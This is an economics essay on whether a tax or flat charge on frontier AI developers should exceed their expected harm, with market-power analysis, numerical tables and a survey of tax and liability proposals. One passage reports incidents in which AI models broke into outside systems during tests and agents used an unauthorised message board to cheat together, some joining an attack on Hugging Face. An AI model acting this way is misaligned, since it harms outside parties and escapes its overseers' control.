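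In *Concentrating intelligence* (2025), Korinek and Vipra expect barriers to entry to grow. They describe fierce competition among the leading developers but also large economies of scale and scope, which may concentrate the market over time. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) links the expected gains from AI to markets that stay open to entrants and let users switch at low cost. Switching seems easy for now, as Sacra reports that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models appear.

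The number of developers at the frontier is close to fixed over a year or two, because a newcomer would need tens of billions of dollars of compute that others have already reserved. Over a longer period, entry seems possible for companies with rich backers. Entry behind the frontier is already easy. A regulator would need different tax rules for these cases, and would have to change the frontier rule if barriers to entry fell.

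### Posted prices and limited capacity

AI developers post prices, whereas Cournot's model assumes that firms choose quantities. The summary of Korinek and Vipra's work describes the developers' pricing as close to Bertrand competition, in which firms undercut one another's prices. If products were identical and capacity unlimited, such competition would leave developers no money for research.

*Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes* (Kreps and Scheinkman, 1983) shows how firms that set prices can still reach Cournot's result. In its model, two firms first build capacity and then compete on price. Each builds only the Cournot quantity, because more capacity would lead to lower prices later. The result depends on which buyers the cheaper firm serves when it can't supply them all. If it first serves the buyers who value the product most, prices settle at the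 Cournot level, but under other assumptions the outcome can be more competitive.

AI developers commit to capacity in advance. Anthropic had signed compute deals worth $630 billion by October 2026, and Tully reports that the company cannot cancel deals making up 70% of that total. Capacity also seems to fall short of demand. Epoch AI's staff estimate that the number of tokens the world can serve grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) likewise found that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, despite record spending.

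But capacity is not a hard limit for any one developer. Anthropic could buy extra compute at short notice if it paid more, and a developer can move chips between research and serving users. Anthropic also lost about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters to price cuts and discounts. A firm that could sell all its capacity at the old price would have little reason to lower that price, unless its new models needed less compute per token.

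Margins offer another check, because in a Cournot market with n equal firms, the margin as a share of the price is 1 divided by the product of n and the price elasticity of demand. OpenAI and Anthropic both kept about 40% of revenue after serving costs in 2025. With five equal firms, that margin would require an elasticity of 0.5, meaning a 10% price cut would raise use by only about 5%. Axios reports that total spending on compute has kept rising as its cost has fallen, which suggests a stronger response, although better models also attract users. If the elasticity were 1.25, a 40% margin would imply only two equal firms.

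The leaders therefore seem to have more market power than five identical Cournot firms would. Differences between their models or limited capacity could explain this. The leaders also may not be fully independent, since Google owns part of Anthropic and supplies much of its compute, so it gains from some of the sales it loses to Anthropic. Cournot's model is a usable approximation for the leading developers only if it allows for these links and for different products.

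Capacity limits can keep a tax from affecting price or output in the short run. Suppose the five firms in the running example have room for only 8 units each. They sell 40 units at a price of 60, and because each would like to sell more, a tax of up to 42 per unit changes neither the price nor the quantity. The firms pay it out of their margins, as cement makers with kilns near full capacity do. But at a tax above 37.5, they no longer cover their fixed costs of 100, so they would not replace their equipment when it wore out. AI chips need replacing much sooner than kilns, so the short run is much shorter for AI firms than for cement makers.

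## Whether a tax on AI risk should exceed estimated harm

An AI risk tax is meant to make AI developers pay for their expected harm to others. Politicians and researchers proposed many taxes on AI in 2025 and 2026, but few were risk taxes. Most aimed to support displaced workers, pay for the strain that data centres put on power grids, or spread AI companies' gains more widely.

No published study seems to apply the free-entry result to AI. The numbers below come from putting rough industry figures into the earlier formulas. They illustrate how the reasoning works and where it fails, and are not estimates of what a government should charge.

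### What the proposals would tax

The most common proposals would tax use or revenue. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill from three US House members, Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee. Major AI companies would pay the greater of 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of their revenue from AI services, and the rates would rise with unemployment. A 3% tax on Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would come to about $1 billion.

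Brookings' *Future tax policy*, by Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, supports token taxes on final users but would exempt sales between businesses. However, tokens are awkward to tax. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) point out in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* that each company defines its own tokens, so the same prompt can produce different counts in different models.

Other proposals would tax computing power. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, names the politician Andrew Yang as a supporter. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists a tax on the number of computing operations each company uses, alongside taxes on data centres' electricity and on carbon emissions. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) argues that governments should help workers adapt instead of slowing AI development. Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already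 Here* objects that a tax which sharply reduces AI use raises little money, while one that raises a lot does little to slow AI. This trade-off is a problem for a tax meant to raise revenue, but a risk tax can succeed even if it collects very little.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would pay with half their stock. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, suggest taxing unusually high profits in response to catastrophic and other risks from large models. They acknowledge that such a tax does not put a price on any particular harm. A developer that took more care would still owe the same share of its profits.

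New York has already enacted the nearest thing to a charge per developer. Its *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* requires large frontier developers to share the cost of a new oversight office. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The payments cover the office's costs, which may bear no relation to the harm developers might do.

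None of these proposals would tax the release of a model. Anthropic has drafted a bill that would instead block models that threaten more than $1 billion of damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

Writers in this debate discuss market power mainly as something to tax. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, notes that governments have long used taxes to check concentrated economic power, and Faivre and Cen suggest taxing the resulting profits. They do not consider how a charge for risk would change the number of developers, or whether its rate should depend on that change.

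### Harm from use and harm from development

Some harm from AI, such as criminal misuse, grows with use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes scams, fraud, influence operations and cyberattacks that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A developer with twice as many customers probably has more criminals among them, so a tax on tokens or revenue would rise with this harm, although honest customers would pay it too. The earlier rules for harm proportional to output apply here, so under free entry the optimal tax exceeds marginal damage only if demand is concave.

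Other harm comes from developing a model, whether or not anyone buys it. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The models also ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released models.

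METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a larger incident at OpenAI. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, about 1,200 AI agents being tested used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that it did not intend to release.

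A company with no customers could have caused any of these incidents, so a tax on revenue would have given developers no reason to prevent them. Faivre and Cen similarly favour taxing purchases when harm grows with use, and taxing development when the harm comes simply from training a large model.

The harm from development, though, depends on how many tests a company runs and how carefully it runs them. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as planned. A flat charge gives a developer no reason to pay for better isolation, because the developer would owe the same amount either way.

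Liability gives an AI company a reason to reduce risk. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) draws on American tort law on unusually dangerous activities, under which a company can owe damages even if it was careful. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer that would put frontier developers' own money at risk and enforce standards among them. Both approaches become weaker as the possible harm grows, because a company can't pay more in damages than it owns.

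### The charge per developer in numbers

The case for charging more than the harm is strongest when all harm comes with each developer, whatever it sells. The earlier formula for the best charge per firm was

T = h + n(F + h)

where h is now the expected yearly harm from one developer, F is its yearly fixed cost and n is the best number of developers. The formula assumes identical products, linear demand and free entry.

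The next table sets every developer's fixed cost first at OpenAI's 2025 research spending ($19.2 billion), then at Anthropic's spending on research compute ($4.1 billion). It assumes a market just large enough for five developers to break even without a charge. Amounts are in billions of dollars a year, and the number of developers need not be a whole number.

| Expected harm per developer (h) | Best number of developers (F = 19.2) | Best charge (F = 19.2) | Charge as a multiple of harm (F = 19.2) | Best charge (F = 4.1) |
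|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 44.2 | – | 9.4 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 44.4 | 444 | 9.7 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 46.4 | 46 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 64.6 | 6.5 | 26.7 |

With the higher fixed cost, a hundredfold increase in harm, from $0.1 billion to $10 billion, raises the charge by less than half. Most of the charge corrects for the research an extra developer funds to win customers from its rivals. Harm makes up half of the charge only when it reaches about $94 billion a year for each developer, nearly five times the fixed cost.

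A charge of $46.4 billion is more than three times OpenAI's revenue in 2025, so neither OpenAI nor any start-up could have paid it. The formula describes a mature market in which each of five developers earns $19.2 billion a year after the cost of serving users. OpenAI earned about $5.5 billion by that measure. The table is therefore a better guide to how the charge depends on harm than to how large the charge should be.

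With whole numbers of developers, a range of charges gives the same result. The next table keeps the fixed cost at $19.2 billion.

| Expected harm per developer | Best number of developers | Charges that leave that number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 28.8 | 2 | 24.0 to 57.6 |
| 28.8 to 240 | 1 | 57.6 to 153.6 |
| Above 240 | 0 | Above 153.6 |

If a developer does $1 billion of harm a year, the charge has to be at least 24 times the harm to keep a third developer out. If the harm is $100 billion, a charge equal to the harm already leaves one developer, which is the best number. If the harm is between $153.6 billion and $240 billion, the charge should be below the harm, because the last developer couldn't afford to pay for all its harm but would still be worth having, since buyers value its product at more than they pay for it.

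With harm of $1 billion, welfare is $235 billion a year without a charge, $251 billion with a charge equal to the harm, and a maximum of $267 billion with two developers. That charge achieves half of the possible gain because it makes the fifth developer, which was only just breaking even, leave. Going from five developers to two costs buyers $86 billion a year, mostly through higher prices.

The part of the tax that exceeds the expected harm should be a flat fee. If a regulator used the table's multiple of 46 as the tax rate on measured risk, a developer would spend up to $46 on precautions to prevent $1 of expected harm. A tax of $1 per dollar of expected harm, plus a flat fee, would limit entry without this waste.

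### When the charge should fall to the harm or below it

**Differences between products.** If an extra sale lowers each rival's price by only half as much as the seller's own (γ = 0.5), the best charge for $1 billion of harm drops from $46.4 billion to $9.4 billion, again in a market for five developers. In this market, the charge falls below the harm only if γ is less than about 0.22. Many companies already move work between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which suggests that for much business use the products are closer substitutes than a γ of 0.22 implies.

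**The shape of demand.** If demand is convex with a constant price elasticity, and one tax rate applies to all expected harm, Sugeta's condition for a rate above marginal damage becomes

share of harm that does not vary with use > margin as a share of the price + 1/n

At OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 margins of about 40%, five equal developers would meet this condition only if more than 60% of all harm came from development rather than use. With two developers, that share would have to be more than 90%. If fraud and other misuse account for even a moderate part of the harm, the best tax rate could easily be below the estimated harm.

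Knowledge spillovers, the unpaid benefits that a developer's research gives others, lower the optimal tax. With harm of $1 billion and identical products, the tax falls to the amount of the harm only if each developer's spillovers are worth about $17 billion a year, or 87% of its research spending. Published research might be worth that much in some years, but nobody has measured its value. Rivals can also learn dangerous capabilities, in which case a spillover adds to the harm as well as the benefit.

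A flat charge can lead each remaining developer to do more research. In the earlier example, five firms each spend 40 on research. A charge of 56 per firm leaves three firms, and each raises its research spending to 56 because it can spread the cost over more customers. The number of firms falls by 40%, but total research falls by only 17%.

If harm is proportional to research spending, the charge therefore reduces harm by a smaller percentage than it reduces the number of firms. It could increase harm if most of the danger comes from the most advanced model. A reader of *Data Taxation*, an older proposal to slow AI by taxing training data, similarly commented that the first company to train a new generation of model creates more risk than companies that later match it. Unlike a flat charge, a tax on training compute would at least discourage larger budgets.

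Entry could either speed up or slow down the race to develop AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showing that splitting an industry's fixed resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed. An entrant would then make its rivals more dangerous too, which is a reason for a higher charge. But in *Power Couple?* (2026), which models the energy use of AI, competition between two developers can lower the return on further improvements, so each has less reason to build larger systems.

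In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. The leading firm may therefore pause until safety research or its rival catches up, while the trailing firm always races. The model has a fixed number of firms, so it does not show what a third would do. Still, h should cover only harm to others because, as in the model, developers already have a reason to avoid losing their own business.

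The free-entry condition fails if developers will accept losses for reasons other than profit. Suppose an owner would pay $5 billion a year for the prestige of having a frontier model, and this prestige is worth nothing to anyone else. The charge then has to be $5 billion higher to keep the same number of developers out. If a government is determined to have a national model whatever it costs, no charge will keep its developer out, and the regulator needs a legal limit instead.

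When entry is blocked, as it nearly is for frontier AI developers over a year or two, a flat charge only moves money from developers to the government, unless it is large enough to force one of them to close. The best tax on use is then marginal damage minus the margin. With margins at 40% of the price and the same constant-elasticity demand, that tax would be positive only if use did harm worth more than 40% of the price. For a company with OpenAI's 2025 revenue, that means harm of more than $5.2 billion a year.

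A charge that only one country collects is also less effective. Faivre and Cen warn that AI companies could move taxed activities elsewhere. If a foreign developer then takes over the customers and does as much harm, the charge has not reduced the total harm.

### How uncertain the harm is

Published figures mostly describe how large a loss could be, not how likely it is. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) defines a catastrophe, in insurance terms, as an unlikely event that causes losses of roughly hundreds of millions of dollars or more. According to the paper, private insurers should be able to cover losses in the low tens of billions, with some strain, but larger disasters, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, would be nearly impossible to insure.

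To get the expected harm h, a regulator has to multiply the loss by its probability, and Faivre and Cen call estimates of catastrophic risk "inherently speculative". If the loss could be anywhere from $1 billion to $20 billion, and its yearly probability for each developer anywhere from 1% to 10%, then h ranges from $10 million to $2 billion, a 200-fold difference. Yet in the first table's market, with a fixed cost of $19.2 billion, the best charge rises only from $44.2 billion to $48.5 billion.

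The charge hardly depends on the harm because it mainly depends on the market, which is also uncertain, so a regulator could estimate the harm perfectly and still set the wrong charge. Replacing OpenAI's research spending with Anthropic's research compute divides the charge by about four when harm is $1 billion, and making the products half as interchangeable divides it by about five.

For the worst disasters, however, estimating the probability accurately matters far more than any correction for entry. If a disaster would cost $10 trillion, a yearly probability of 0.1% gives expected harm of $10 billion per developer, while 1% gives $100 billion and 10% gives $1 trillion. In the example, the best number of developers falls from two to one to none as the probability rises.

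Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes that the American government have insurers price hypothetical AI disasters, as it already does with terrorist attacks. This could considerably narrow the range of estimated losses. It would probably help less with estimating the disasters' probabilities, since there is no record of similar disasters to draw on.

### Competition policy under another name

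The first table supports a strong argument against a charge above the harm. Even with no harm, the best charge is $44.2 billion per developer, because developers duplicate each other's research. The same reasoning would apply to any industry with high fixed costs and close substitutes, so it is hard to justify singling out AI or calling the whole charge a price for risk.

The charge could also work against other aims of competition policy. Ramzanali wants taxes to limit concentrated power, but a charge that leaves only two developers in the market would concentrate control over the technology, even if it took most of their profits. At the lowest charge that keeps a third developer out, each of the two would still make about $34 billion a year in profit. Faivre and Cen warn that lobbying could turn an AI tax into protection for incumbents. The largest developers would have reason to support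 a charge that only they could afford.

A regulator may be able to charge for risk but not to limit entry or enforce competition law. In that case, it should still consider how the charge affects the market. The standard argument for taxing a polluting monopolist below marginal damage rests on the same principle, since the tax is lowered because the monopolist already produces too little. Anyone who accepts that argument should also accept raising the tax when too many firms enter.

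This reply justifies considering entry, but not imposing a large surcharge on uncertain evidence. If products are identical and harm is $1 billion, a charge equal to the harm leaves welfare 6% below the best level. If the regulator instead imposes the $46.4 billion charge suited to identical products when γ is really 0.5, only one developer remains and welfare is 34% below the best level. In that market, a $1 billion charge would have left four developers, the best number. A more cautious surcharge of just over $24 billion would leave two and reduce the loss to 9%, which is still more than the 6% lost by charging only the harm when products are identical.

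Even if a single agency has only one instrument, governments can also review mergers, license developers or make them liable for damage. If a legislature decides that the industry has too many developers, it can set a licence fee and defend it on those grounds. An agency with authority only over risk should charge for expected harm, and focus on estimating that harm and rewarding developers that reduce it.
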